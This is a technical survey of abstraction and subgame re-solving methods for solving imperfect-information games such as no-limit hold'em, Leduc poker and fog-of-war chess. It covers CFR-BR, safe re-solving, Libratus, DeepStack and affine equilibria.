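No machine can run CFR on full no-limit hold'em, so researchers build and solve an *abstraction*, a smaller game made by merging information sets or removing actions. *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games* (Sandholm, 2015) describes three steps: a program generates a small game that is strategically similar to the original, computes a near-equilibrium of the small game, and maps that strategy back to the original. Most of the difficulties arise because a real opponent is not restricted to the small game.

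### Merging hands

An abstraction that merges only equivalent situations is *lossless*, which means that an equilibrium of the small game is also an equilibrium of the full one. In hold'em, for example, the ace and king of hearts are worth exactly as much as the ace and king of spades before any shared cards appear, so a player can treat them alike. Merging hands that differ only in suit labels reduces the 1,326 starting hands to 169, and the 56 billion card combinations of the last round to about 2.4 billion. Because the four suits can be relabelled in only 24 ways, this method can shrink the game by at most a factor of 24.

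A *lossy* abstraction also merges hands that are merely similar into groups called buckets, and the solver finds one strategy per bucket. A simple measure of similarity is *expected hand strength*, the chance of beating a random opposing hand, averaged over the shared cards still to come. It does not separate a middling pair, which may stay near one half whatever cards come, from a hand that needs one more heart for a flush and will end up either very strong or nearly worthless. Averaging the square of the final strength separates them. A hand that always ends at 0.5 has an average square of 0.25, while a hand that ends at 0 or 1 equally often has an average square of 0.5. *Potential-aware* methods keep more detail by computing each hand's probability of moving into each bucket of the next round and grouping hands whose probabilities are similar.

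A second choice is how much the player remembers. Under *perfect recall* a player never forgets anything it once knew or did. With ten buckets per round, the player can then have seen 10⁴ = 10,000 different bucket sequences by the last round. Under *imperfect recall* the player may forget earlier buckets, which frees memory to distinguish current hands more finely. *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) compares two abstractions of limit hold'em with about 57 million information sets each, one with ten buckets and perfect recall and the other with 9,000 buckets and imperfect recall.

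Kroer and Sandholm point out in *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds* that a game with imperfect recall, where players forget some of what they knew earlier, may have no Nash equilibrium in the usual sense, and that finding one when it exists is NP-hard. CFR also loses its general convergence guarantee in these games. Poker programmers used imperfect recall anyway because it produced stronger strategies.

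### Limiting the bets and translating them back

In no-limit games the abstraction must also reduce the number of bet sizes. Early programs often allowed only two or three, typically a bet equal to the pot and a bet of everything the player has left ("all-in"). A real opponent can bet any amount, so the program has to treat an unfamiliar bet as one it knows. This is called *translation*, and its errors can build up quickly. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of an opponent who bets 5 chips into a pot of 4. A program that treats this as a pot-sized bet and calls will record a pot of 12 chips when it actually holds 14, and each later mistranslation adds to the error.

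Suppose that the bet is x, measured in pots, and that the nearest sizes in the abstraction are A below it and B above it. Sandholm and Sam Ganzfried proposed in 2013 that the program should treat the bet as A with probability

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

and as B otherwise. A bluff of x risks x to win 1, so it breaks even when the opponent calls with probability 1/(1 + x). The formula picks the mixture of A and B that preserves this calling rate. Take A = 1, an all-in of B = 10, and a bet of 5.5 pots, exactly halfway. The right calling rate is 1/6.5, or 15 per cent, and the formula treats the bet as all-in 85 per cent of the time. A program that split evenly because 5.5 is halfway would call 30 per cent of the time, and an opponent could profit by betting 5.5 pots only with strong hands.

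The formula's output also changes smoothly with x, A and B. If a rule's output jumps, an opponent can look for the bet size just past the jump. Sandholm reports that most leading teams in the annual computer poker competition adopted the formula, but in 2015 he still considered translation a significant weakness because clever bet sizes made even the best no-limit programs highly exploitable.

*Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) tries to avoid a fixed list of bet sizes. It keeps fold, call and all-in as separate actions and treats every other bet as a continuous fraction of the pot. The program learns a mixture of five bell curves over that fraction. Their centres start evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale between a third of the pot and three times the pot, and move during training. The program rounds each sampled bet to the nearest legal amount.

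### When a finer abstraction gives a worse strategy

Waugh and colleagues tested the expectation that a larger abstraction, which is closer to the real game, gives a better strategy. They used Leduc hold'em, which has a deck of two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player antes one chip and receives a private card, and one shared card appears between the two betting rounds. A private card that pairs the shared card wins; otherwise the higher private card wins.

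They gave each player a full or a coarse view of the cards, solved the resulting game, and computed how much a perfect opponent in the real game would win from player 1. "JQ.K" means that a player can tell a king from the other two ranks but not a jack from a queen, and "J.Q.K" means that the player can tell all three apart. In every coarse view, the player sees only whether the shared card matches the private card in rank. The figures are in thousandths of a bet per hand, where a bet is two chips.

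| Player 1's view | Opponent's view | Player 1's exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| JQ.K | JQ.K | 272.2 |
| J.Q.K | JQ.K | 401.3 |
| full | JQ.K | 348.9 |
| J.Q.K | J.Q.K | 359.9 |
| JQK (no ranks) | full | 219.3 |
| JQ.K | full | 69.0 |
| J.Q.K | full | 55.2 |
| full | full | 0 |

When the opponent's view stayed at JQ.K, which groups jacks with queens, giving player 1 full information raised player 1's exploitability from 272.2 to 348.9. Refining both players' views from JQ.K to J.Q.K, which separates jacks from queens, raised it from 272.2 to 359.9. Competition teams made this kind of refinement each year as their computing power grew.

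An abstract game can have many equilibria, and a solver returns whichever it reaches, so bad luck might explain the result. The team therefore also computed the least exploitable equilibrium of each abstract game. For full information against JQ.K, its exploitability was 290.3, still worse than 272.2. Luck matters a good deal in other cases. With full information against an opponent who cannot tell queens from kings, the solver's equilibrium had an exploitability of 345.7, compared with 232.9 for the least exploitable one.

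Allowing more bet sizes in the simplified game can also make the resulting strategy more exploitable. In a no-limit version of Leduc poker, solving a game in which both players could bet only all-in produced a strategy for player 1 with an exploitability of 238.0 thousandths of a chip per hand. When both players could also make a pot-sized bet, the exploitability rose to 373.3.

The cause is easiest to see in a game with one simultaneous move. The row player chooses A or B, the column player chooses a, b, c or d, and the entries are the row player's winnings:

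| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In one abstraction, the row player has only B and the column player has only c. The row player must play B, which wins at least 5 in the full game. A finer abstraction also gives the row player A. Against c, A wins 8 and B wins 5, so the solver always plays A. In the full game, an opponent answers with d and holds the row player to 0.

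Adding opponent moves to the reduced game can also make the resulting strategy worse. If the column player has only a and b, any strategy that plays B at least five times in eight is an equilibrium strategy for the row player. These strategies include the optimum for the full game, B eight times in nine, which guarantees 5.33 there. Even the worst of them guarantees 3.75. Adding c leaves a single solution, B six times in eleven, which guarantees only 3.27 in the full game. The move c makes B less attractive, while d, the move that makes B necessary, is still missing.

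In both cases the solver has adapted to an opponent limited to a smaller version of the game. In Leduc, an opponent who can't tell a jack from a queen must respond to a bet the same way with both, and a better-informed player 1 learns bets that profit from this. Those bets lose money against an opponent who can tell the two cards apart.

### The proved exception

As expected, in the last four rows of the Leduc table, the more player 1 could see, the less exploitable its strategy was. Waugh and colleagues proved that in a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, a finer abstraction for player 1 never makes its strategy more exploitable when the opponent plays without abstraction. Solving such a game finds the allowed strategy for player 1 that has the best worst case against every real opponent strategy. A finer abstraction allows all the old strategies and some new ones, because a player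 who can distinguish two hands may still play them alike, so the best worst case cannot get worse.

The effect is large. A player 1 that did not know its own card until the shared card appeared, but trained against an unabstracted opponent, scored 219.3. This was better than a player 1 with full information scored after training against any of the coarse opponents. In the no-limit version, a player 1 whose only bet was all-in scored 5.7 when trained against an opponent with every bet, and 238.0 when the opponent could also bet only all-in.

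The obstacle is memory, since the solver has to store a strategy for the unabstracted opponent. For limit hold'em this would take 140 terabytes.

### Convergence in the wrong game

Leduc is tiny, and competition results suggested that bigger abstractions helped in real poker. Nobody could check this until 2011, when Johanson and colleagues found a fast way to compute exact best responses in limit hold'em. They used ten years of processor time to measure the exploitability of more than three dozen strategies. Strategies became less exploitable as their abstractions grew, both for each of the four ways of grouping hands that they tried and for the University of Alberta's competition entries over four years. In two of the comparisons, the larger abstraction was a strict refinement that only split the buckets of the smaller one, from five to ten and from six to twelve. Both splits reduced exploitability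 slightly. Pathologies therefore seem uncommon at this scale, although two strict refinements are a small sample.

Oddly, the solver sometimes produced a less exploitable strategy when it used the wrong payoffs. When the winner of each hand received 7 per cent more than the rules allow, the resulting strategy had an exploitability of 227.5 mbb/g, against 235.3 for the equilibrium of the same abstraction with correct payoffs. The team tentatively suggested that the change masked some of the errors caused by the abstraction.

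They also tracked a strategy's exploitability in the real game while CFR ran on the abstract game. Exploitability fell quickly at first, then rose slowly and steadily, even as the error in the abstract game kept shrinking. They called this *overfitting*, by analogy with a machine-learning model that improves on its training data while getting worse on new data. In the 2012 tests, real-game exploitability with the ten-bucket abstraction reached its lowest point, 277 mbb/g, after 45 minutes and then climbed to 305. With the 9,000-bucket abstraction, it reached 241 within an hour and then climbed to 289.

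Running a solver longer on an abstraction can therefore make the strategy worse in the full game, as well as waste computation. Measuring exploitability in the abstract game doesn't reveal this harm, so it has to be measured in the full game. Sandholm mentions a partial remedy, which is to make the finished strategy less random, for example by dropping rarely used actions.

### CFR-BR

Johanson and colleagues' algorithm, *CFR-BR*, uses the proved exception without storing the opponent's strategy. The abstracted player updates its strategy with CFR, while the opponent plays a best response in the full game on every iteration. A player who always best-responds never has positive regret, so the link between regret and equilibrium still holds. The abstracted player's average strategy converges to the least exploitable strategy that the abstraction can express, with the usual 1/√T bound. Pathologies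 and overfitting cannot occur, because the solver directly reduces exploitability in the full game.

Computing a best response to the whole game on every iteration would be too slow, since each one takes 76 days of processor time even with the fast method. The algorithm therefore splits the tree into a small *trunk*, for example the first two betting rounds, and the many subgames below it. Each iteration samples one set of shared cards and computes the opponent's best response only in the subgame that follows. It uses that response to update the abstracted player, then discards it. In the trunk, the opponent uses ordinary CFR and keeps its regrets. With a two-round trunk and 48 processor cores, the opponent's side of the computation needs 1.07 gigabytes of memory instead of 140 terabytes.

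The team first checked the method on a two-round game small enough to store in full. Ordinary CFR with both players abstracted gave an exploitability of 144 mbb/g. CFR with only one player abstracted gave 81, and CFR-BR converged to the same figure. In limit hold'em the gains were larger:

| Abstraction of limit hold'em | Information sets | CFR | CFR-BR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 buckets, perfect recall | 57 million | 305 mbb/g | 92.6 mbb/g |
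| 9,000 buckets, imperfect recall | 57 million | 289 mbb/g | 60.7 mbb/g |
| Alberta's 2011 competition entry | 5.8 billion | 104.4 mbb/g | 41.2 mbb/g |

CFR-BR found less exploitable strategies in abstractions with 57 million information sets than CFR had found in one a hundred times larger. Even in a two-bucket abstraction with 96,056 information sets, CFR-BR's strategy was exploitable for 218 mbb/g, less than CFR's strategy in either of the 57-million-set abstractions. Most of the exploitability of earlier programs therefore came from the choice of strategy within the abstraction, not from the abstraction's coarseness. CFR-BR's best result, 41.2 mbb/g, was the record for the game until Cepheus, which used no lossy abstraction, reduced exploitability to less than 1 mbb/g.

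CFR-BR also gives a fair way to compare abstractions. It approaches the least exploitable strategy that each abstraction allows, whereas CFR's result depends on which abstract equilibrium it reaches and when it stops. With CFR-BR, three ten-bucket abstractions of the same size, differing only in the measure of hand strength, produced strategies with exploitability between 87.5 and 107.4 mbb/g.

The CFR-BR strategies were less exploitable but did worse in actual matches. They lost between 17 and 26 mbb/g to CFR strategies from the same abstraction, and did worse than those strategies against the 2011 competition entry. An equilibrium of the abstract game cannot lose on average to any strategy within the abstraction, and CFR-BR gives up that protection to be safer against opponents outside it. It is the better choice for a guarantee against any opponent, but not necessarily for winning a tournament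 against other abstraction-based programs. It also requires computing best responses in complete subgames, and in no-limit hold'em with deep stacks even a single subgame is too large for that.

### Abstractions with proved error bounds

A bound on the error that abstraction introduces would make it unnecessary to measure exploitability afterwards. The proofs compare each information set in the full game with its replacement in the abstraction, and add up the differences in payoffs and in card probabilities. Marc Lanctot and colleagues proved a bound in 2012 that grows in proportion to the number of information sets. Kroer and Sandholm later proved bounds that replace that number with the height of the game tree and, for some perfect-recall abstractions, with a constant.

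All these results assume that the situations merged into one information set have matching histories in the abstract game, including the same sequence of the players' information sets and actions. The best practical hand groupings use imperfect recall, which violates this condition. Kroer and Sandholm's 2018 framework removes the condition and provides an exact formula for the error. It also provides the first bounds for abstract strategies that are only approximate equilibria, the kind solvers produce.

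However, the formula depends on the particular strategy and on the best response to it in the full game, so evaluating it takes the same computation as measuring exploitability directly. This makes it more useful for explaining an error than for predicting one. Simpler bounds that can be computed in advance still need a version of the old condition, and Kroer and Sandholm use two examples to show why.

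In the first example, player 1 chooses left or right in one of two equally likely situations, which the abstraction merges because their corresponding payoffs differ by at most ε. Player 2 can tell the situations apart and responds so that left earns player 1 a prize v in the first situation and nothing in the second, while right does the reverse. Player 1 always wins v in the full game but only v/2 on average after the merge, however small ε is. In the second example, a zero-sum game, the payoffs match exactly, yet the player whose situations are merged still loses half a point. Similar payoffs therefore don't make a merge safe, because the other player may act differently in the two situations.

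### Higher-resolution and learned abstractions

Work since 2025 has concentrated on better ways to group hands. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) counts how many classes of hold'em hand a method can distinguish if it considers only the present hand and its future prospects. The leading methods, including the one used in Libratus, consider only these two things.

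| Shared cards | Lossless | Present and future only | Past rounds as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 169 | 169 | 169 |
| 3 | 1,286,792 | 1,137,132 | 1,241,210 |
| 4 | 55,190,538 | 2,337,912 | 42,040,233 |
| 5 | 2,428,287,420 | 20,687 | 638,585,633 |

In the last round there are no cards to come, so a hand is reduced to its chances of winning, tying and losing against a random opponent. Only 20,687 combinations of these chances occur, so adding buckets beyond that number cannot help. A missed flush can fall into the same bucket as a hand that was weak all along. The team tested whether information from earlier rounds helps, using Numeral211, a three-round game with a 40-card deck that they designed to be small enough for exact measurement. Buckets that included this information gave strategies almost as good as those from the lossless abstraction, and buckets that ignored it gave much worse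 ones.

That comparison favoured the method with more groups. *KrwEmd* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares methods using the same number of groups. Its algorithm describes a hand by its chances of winning, tying and losing in the current and each earlier round, and groups hands whose chances are close. With 100, 225 and 396 groups in the three rounds, it beat two established methods under every weighting of past against present. The best weighting counted the current round most heavily, in the ratio 16 to 4 to 1. All the methods overfitted when both players were abstracted, but they ranked the same against an unabstracted opponent, so the researchers saw no sign of pathologies.

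With buckets, two hands either share a strategy completely or not at all. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces buckets with a set of "advisors", each with its own strategy. A neural network, trained beforehand to predict hand strength, gives every hand weights over the advisors that sum to 1. The hand's strategy is the weighted average of the advisors' strategies, and the solver divides the hand's regret among the advisors by the same weights. Regret from one hand therefore also changes the strategies of similar hands, without forcing them to play identically. With as many advisors as the bucketing methods it was compared with had buckets, this method reached clearly lower exploitability on Numeral211. The paper proves only that an advisor's regret falls when it acts alone, and gives no proof of convergence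 in the original game.

The two studies reached different results on the older methods. The first found that clustering with past rounds was clearly better than clustering without them, while the second found the two roughly equal. The first ran for 37 billion iterations and the second sampled about a billion hands, so the benefit of using past rounds may appear only in long runs.

Other recent methods aim to work without any knowledge of poker. Li and Huang (2026), in *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, run a few iterations of CFR on the full game, record what each hand earns at every decision, and group hands with similar earnings. Ten iterations were usually enough to beat groupings based on hand strength or rank, and exploitability fell by up to about 80 per cent in three different games. Because the iterations run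 on the full game, the method in this form suits games that a solver can traverse ten times but not thousands of times. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) adapts methods that represent words as vectors and tests them on enlarged versions of Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em.

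## Re-solving parts of the game during play

An abstraction has to cover every situation that could arise, so its solution is coarse everywhere. Researchers call this strategy, computed in advance for the whole game, the *blueprint*. Only one line of play happens in an actual game, so a program can start from the blueprint and use its thinking time to solve that part again in more detail. With hidden information, however, re-solving can produce a strategy worse than the blueprint.

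### Why a position cannot be solved alone

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* illustrates the problem with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. The first player chooses in secret and the second player then replies. In equilibrium both choose rock with probability 0.4, paper with 0.4 and scissors with 0.2. Against that reply, the first player's three actions earn:

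- rock: −0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0
- paper: 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0
- scissors: −0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 0

A chess-style search one move deep would replace each resulting position with its equilibrium value. In rock-paper-scissors, the values after rock, paper and scissors are all 0, so the search would score always playing rock the same as the equilibrium mix. A second player who noticed this would play paper and win every time. The zeros are correct only while the second player keeps playing the equilibrium mix, and the second player has no reason to do so once the first player has left equilibrium.

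Re-solving can also make the second player's strategy exploitable. *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) considers rock-paper-scissors after the first player has moved. If the second player assumes that the first chose each move with equal probability, every reply earns 0, so a solver may return "always rock". That strategy is badly exploitable, even though the blueprint was the game's only equilibrium and the solver was exact. The paper also gives a condition that rules this out: every strategy that is badly exploitable in the whole game must also be badly exploitable within the re-solved part. Rock-paper-scissors does not meet this condition because the first player has no moves left in the re-solved part.

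The game Coin Toss, from *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, shows how the right play can depend on a part of the game that the players never reached. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only the first player sees it. The first player may sell the coin, which earns $0.50 with heads and loses $0.50 with tails, or play on. If the first player plays on, the second player guesses the side. A correct guess costs the first player $1 and a wrong one earns $1. (The second player may also forfeit and pay the dollar, which is never sensible.)

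The second player should guess heads 25 per cent of the time. Playing on then earns the first player $0.50 with heads and −$0.50 with tails, the same as selling, and the average is zero. If the two selling prices are swapped, the second player should guess heads 75 per cent of the time, even though the guessing part of the game is the same.

### Unsafe and safe re-solving

*Unsafe* re-solving assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far. The program deals hands according to each player's range under the blueprint and solves the rest of the game. Suppose that in the Coin Toss blueprint the first player plays on with three quarters of the heads and half of the tails. The second player guesses heads half the time and tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits. When the first player plays on, the coin is then heads 60 per cent of the time, so the solver always guesses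 heads. An opponent who sells every head and plays on with every tail earns an average of $0.75 per game against this strategy, compared with at most $0.50 against the blueprint.

*Safe* re-solving guarantees the opponent no more than it could already get. Let V(I, σ) be what the opponent earns from information set I onwards by playing a best response to strategy σ. The new strategy must satisfy

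V(I, new) ≤ V(I, blueprint)

for every opponent information set I at the start of the re-solved part. Exploitability then cannot rise. An opponent who avoids this part earns what it earned before, and one who enters it does so through some I, where the constraint limits its winnings.

A solver can enforce the constraint by adding an opponent move at the start of the re-solved part. With each hand, the opponent either plays on or takes a fixed payoff equal to V(I, blueprint). Researchers call the modified game a *gadget game*. The solver deals hands according to only chance and the program's own past play, so it needs no assumption about the opponent's range.

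In Coin Toss the payments are $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. Guessing heads between 50 and 75 per cent of the time meets the constraint. So does the blueprint, with its pointless forfeits, and a solver may return it. *Max-margin* solving instead makes the smallest margin across the opponent's hands as large as possible. A hand's margin is the amount by which the opponent's winnings with that hand fall below the payment. If a best response to the new strategy reaches the re-solved part with some hand, exploitability falls by at least that hand's margin times the probability that chance and the program's own play allow it. In Coin Toss the margin is $0.25 and tails has probability 1/2, so exploitability falls by $0.125.

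*Reach* solving also takes account of mistakes the opponent must have made to get this far. A first player who plays on with heads gives up $0.50 from selling and, against the blueprint, gets $0 in return. The solver can raise the payment for heads by that $0.50, a *gift*, without making it attractive to play on, and can then defend better against tails. Applied to Coin Toss, the methods give:

| Second player's strategy | Guess heads | Guess tails | Forfeit | Best opponent earns |
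|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50% | 25% | 25% | $0.50 |
| Unsafe | 100% | 0 | 0 | $0.75 |
| Max-margin | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0 | $0.375 |
| Reach, with max-margin | 50% | 50% | 0 | $0.25 |
| Optimal | 25% | 75% | 0 | $0 |

A program that re-solves whichever part of the game it reaches has in effect re-solved every part it could reach, since the opponent can steer towards any of them. It therefore has to divide a gift among the continuations that follow. If a gift of $0.50 leads to two equally likely continuations and the program raises the opponent's payoff by $1 in each, the opponent's expected gain is $1, twice the gift.

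### Estimated payments

The guarantee is only relative to the blueprint, so a poor blueprint can still lead to a poor result. An alternative is to set the payments to an estimate of what the opponent would earn if both players played well. Such estimates can be good even when the strategies behind them are bad. In one case, an abstraction with 0.02 per cent of the full game's size produced strategies that a perfect opponent could beat by 112 and 21 mbb/g, but its estimate of the game value was 35 mbb/g, close to the true value of about 37.

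With estimated payments the result can be more exploitable than the blueprint, but a bound still holds in games where all actions are public. If no estimate is off by more than Δ, max-margin solving gives a strategy with

exploitability ≤ e\* + 2Δ

where e\* is the lowest exploitability that anyone could reach by changing only the re-solved parts.

Exact constraints can also make a solver reject a better strategy because of a tiny difference. Suppose the estimated payments for two of the opponent's hands are 1 and 10. One strategy limits the opponent to 0.99 and 9.99 with those hands, while another limits them to 1.01 and 0. The constraint rules out the second strategy because it exceeds the first payment by 0.01, though it is clearly the better choice if the estimates are uncertain. Treating each payment as a random draw around its estimate solves this problem.

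### What the methods achieved in poker

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* measured exploitability in reduced versions of no-limit hold'em that were small enough to compute exact best responses. One version ends after the second betting round (the flop) and another after the third (the turn). Each blueprint grouped the hands of the last round into buckets, and the program then re-solved that round without buckets. The figures are in mbb/g, and the flop columns are for the larger of two betting structures.

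| Method | Flop, 200 buckets | Flop, 2,000 | Flop, 30,000 | Turn, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Safe, payments from the blueprint | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Safe, max-margin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Safe, max-margin with gifts | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
| Estimated payments with gifts and random draws | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

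Unsafe re-solving beat every method with a full guarantee in three of the four test cases. In the fourth, which had the best flop blueprint, it made the strategy almost ten times more exploitable. A user can't tell from the procedure which result to expect. Re-solving with estimated payoffs did about as well as unsafe re-solving at its best and avoided the large increase in exploitability.

*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) partly explains the weak results for the strictly safe methods. It shows that a gadget game usually has infinitely many equilibria, and that these can differ widely in exploitability when the program uses them in the full game. The solver only has to make the opponent decline to enter the subgame. Once the opponent declines with a certain hand, playing better against that hand doesn't improve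 the solver's result in the gadget game, even though a real opponent may reach the subgame with it.

Their remedy makes the opponent enter with every hand at least occasionally, in proportion to its range under the blueprint. The solver then uses the information in the blueprint to choose among solutions that are all safe. On Leduc hold'em, liar's dice and Goofspiel (a card game of simultaneous bids), this cut exploitability by more than half in some cases and did not raise it in any. With simple blueprint payoffs, it performed about as well as unsafe re-solving and kept the safety guarantee. In Leduc, the simpler gadget game outperformed max-margin solving once the solver used the blueprint's ranges, contrary to the common view that max-margin solving is always better.

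### Nested re-solving and Libratus

Re-solving can also replace bet translation. When the opponent bets an amount missing from the abstraction, the program can add that bet, solve the part of the game after it, and repeat this for each later bet that is missing. This method is called *nested* re-solving.

To test nested re-solving, Brown and Sandholm gave one player bets of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 times the pot and left the 0.75 bet out of the other player's abstraction. With the translation formula described earlier, the player without the bet was exploitable for 1,465 mbb/g. Nested re-solving reduced this to between 119 and 150 mbb/g, and max-margin solving with gifts did best. Even the "safe" versions used estimated payments, because the blueprint had no values for positions after a bet it did not include. Their exploitability was therefore low in this test, but it is not guaranteed to be no higher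 than the blueprint's.

Libratus used these methods. It played the first two betting rounds from a precomputed strategy, then re-solved the rest of the game when it reached the third round and again after every later opponent bet. In January 2017 it beat four heads-up specialists by 147 mbb/g over 120,000 hands, with a 95 per cent interval of ±77.

### Stopping before the end of the game

When Libratus re-solved during play, it always solved to the end of the hand, which was too slow in the first two rounds. It therefore needed a detailed strategy for those rounds computed in advance, which took millions of processor-core hours and terabytes of memory. In longer games, a solver needs a way to stop partway, which brings back the problem of the three zeros.

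One answer is to let the opponent choose how to play the rest of the game when the search reaches its depth limit. In the rock-paper-scissors variant, the opponent would pick rock, paper or scissors there, so the first player can no longer treat the three actions as equal, and the solver recovers the probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* proves that this reconstructs an equilibrium strategy if the program has the values of its own equilibrium strategy against every sensible opponent continuation, and what the opponent could earn with each hand at the start of the re-solved part.

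Poker has too many continuations to list, so in practice the opponent chooses from a handful. A simple way to produce them is to distort the blueprint, for example by multiplying all its folding probabilities by ten. Even a few options allow many combined strategies because the opponent chooses separately at each information set. Ten options at 100 information sets give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. In a test on flop hold'em with an unfamiliar bet, using a single continuation did worse than simple translation. With 16, exploitability was close to that of an abstraction that had included the bet from the start, and the solver worked on a game about 10,000 times smaller than one running to the end of the hand.

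The same work produced Modicum, which needed 700 core hours of preparation and played on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. It beat Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 winner of the computer poker competition, by 6 ± 5 mbb/g, and Slumbot, the 2018 winner, by 11 ± 9 mbb/g. A version with one continuation lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 10 ± 8 mbb/g. Nobody could compute Modicum's exploitability in the full game, but it beat two restricted versions of local best response, a test that searches for profitable counter-strategies.

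### Learned value functions

DeepStack, a poker program from 2017, re-solves at every decision, a procedure known as *continual re-solving*. It does not need a blueprint, because from one decision to the next it needs only its own range and the values that the opponent could get with each hand. Since a position has a definite value once both players' ranges are known, a neural network can learn to predict the value of each private hand from the public position and the two ranges. ReBeL, from 2020, learns its value function through self-play, solving short look-aheads with the current network and training the network on the results.

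These functions require a lot of computation. In heads-up no-limit hold'em, the network takes more than 2,000 numbers as input and returns more than 1,000. The ranges at the depth limit change whenever the strategy above it changes, so the solver must call the network again on each iteration, perhaps 500 times per decision. Training DeepStack took over a million core hours. It beat professional players, though not the very best ones, and was never shown to beat the leading programs of the time.

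The effect of errors in the value function follows from a short argument. Let f(x) be the worst-case result of strategy x with the true values at the depth limit, and g(x) the result with the network's values. If the network is never wrong by more than δ, f and g differ by at most δ for every x. The solver picks the strategy x̂ that maximises g, while the best choice would have been x\*. Then

f(x̂) ≥ g(x̂) − δ ≥ g(x\*) − δ ≥ f(x\*) − 2δ

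so one exact solve loses at most 2δ, the same form as the bound for estimated payments. An inexact solver adds its own error. DeepStack's designers proved a bound of this kind for the complete procedure, with one term proportional to the error of the value function and another that shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of solver iterations per decision.

The δ in these bounds is the largest error over all positions and ranges that matter, whereas the error measured in training is an average over sampled ones. An opponent can steer towards the positions where the network is worst, so a small average error does not establish a small δ. For full no-limit hold'em, nobody has the true values to compare the network's estimates against. The bounds show what a better network or a longer solve can improve, but they have not yielded a numerical bound for any of these programs.

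### When the hidden states cannot be listed

All the safe methods so far begin by listing every state that is consistent with common knowledge. The list must cover more than the opponent's possible hands, because the opponent's play depends on what it thinks the program may hold, and so on. In heads-up hold'em the list has at most 1.6 million entries, one for each way of dealing two cards to each player.

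In fog-of-war chess, also called dark chess, each player sees only the squares that their own pieces can move to, and wins by capturing the king. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2025) calculate that a player may have to consider a million positions, sometimes a billion, and that the common-knowledge set can reach 10¹⁸ positions. They show two positions, each two moves into the game, that look unrelated but are connected by nine levels of "I think that you think".

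*Knowledge-limited subgame solving* drops the distant levels of common knowledge. In its simplest form, the program keeps the positions it considers possible, along with those the opponent might then consider possible, and treats its own strategy everywhere else as fixed. This gives up the safety guarantee. *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, by Zhang and Sandholm, gives a counterexample in which chance picks a number from 1 to 100 and shows it to only one player. Both players then choose heads or tails, and the uninformed player wins a chip if the choices match and loses one otherwise.

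Suppose the informed player's blueprint chooses heads 52 per cent of the time for every number. An opponent who always chooses heads wins 0.04 chips per game. When the program re-solves for number 17, it holds its play for the other 99 numbers fixed. Heads is still too frequent overall, so the program chooses tails for 17 to compensate. It makes the same correction for every other number, so it always plays tails, and an opponent who always chooses tails wins one chip per game.

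The program is safe again if it stores each new solution and uses it only in later games, because the opponent's moves in the current game then do not influence which part of the strategy changes. It is also safe if it re-solves only at information sets that are chosen before play and cannot interfere with each other. The third result gives a weaker guarantee without these restrictions. If the blueprint is an exact equilibrium and the program re-solves in the simplest way at every information set, its strategy is an *affine equilibrium*.

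An affine equilibrium combines equilibrium strategies using weights that sum to 1 but may be negative. Each equilibrium strategy earns exactly the game value v against any equilibrium strategy of the opponent. Payoffs combine in the same proportions as the strategies, so the combination also earns v against those strategies, but it may earn less than v against other opponents.

The small matrix game from the section on abstraction, restricted to columns a and b, shows the difference. Against a and b respectively, action A earns the row player 7 and 2, and B earns 7 and 10. The game value is 7, the column player's only equilibrium strategy is a, and the row player is in equilibrium when playing B with probability at least 5/8. Combining "B with probability 5/8" at weight 8/3 and "always B" at weight −5/3 gives "always A", which earns 7 against a but only 2 against b. To exploit it, the column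 player has to switch to b, and a row player who then changes to B earns 10. An opponent can profit from an affine equilibrium only by playing a strategy that can itself be exploited.

The theorem starts from an exact equilibrium, which is not available for any large game, so Zhang and Sandholm tested the method on small games, using blueprints they deliberately forced to play bad actions some of the time. On a payoff scale from −1 to 1, re-solving at every information set cut exploitability from 0.0124 to 0.0015 in Kuhn poker, from 0.181 to 0.125 in liar's dice, and only from 0.0207 to 0.0191 in Leduc hold'em. Re-solving lowered exploitability in every test except a matching-pennies game resembling the counterexample, where exploitability rose from 0.0013 to 0.0098. A first dark chess program built on the method lost 9–1 to the world's highest-rated player.

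### Fog-of-war chess

Their later program, Obscuro, keeps a list of all positions consistent with what it has seen, usually up to a million, and samples a few hundred to reason about. It drops every position that, as far as it can tell, both players know to be impossible. Unlike its predecessor, it re-optimises its own play in all the positions that remain. Predictive CFR+ solves the resulting game while two other processor threads extend the game tree. Stockfish 14, an engine for ordinary chess, evaluates the positions at the edge of the tree.

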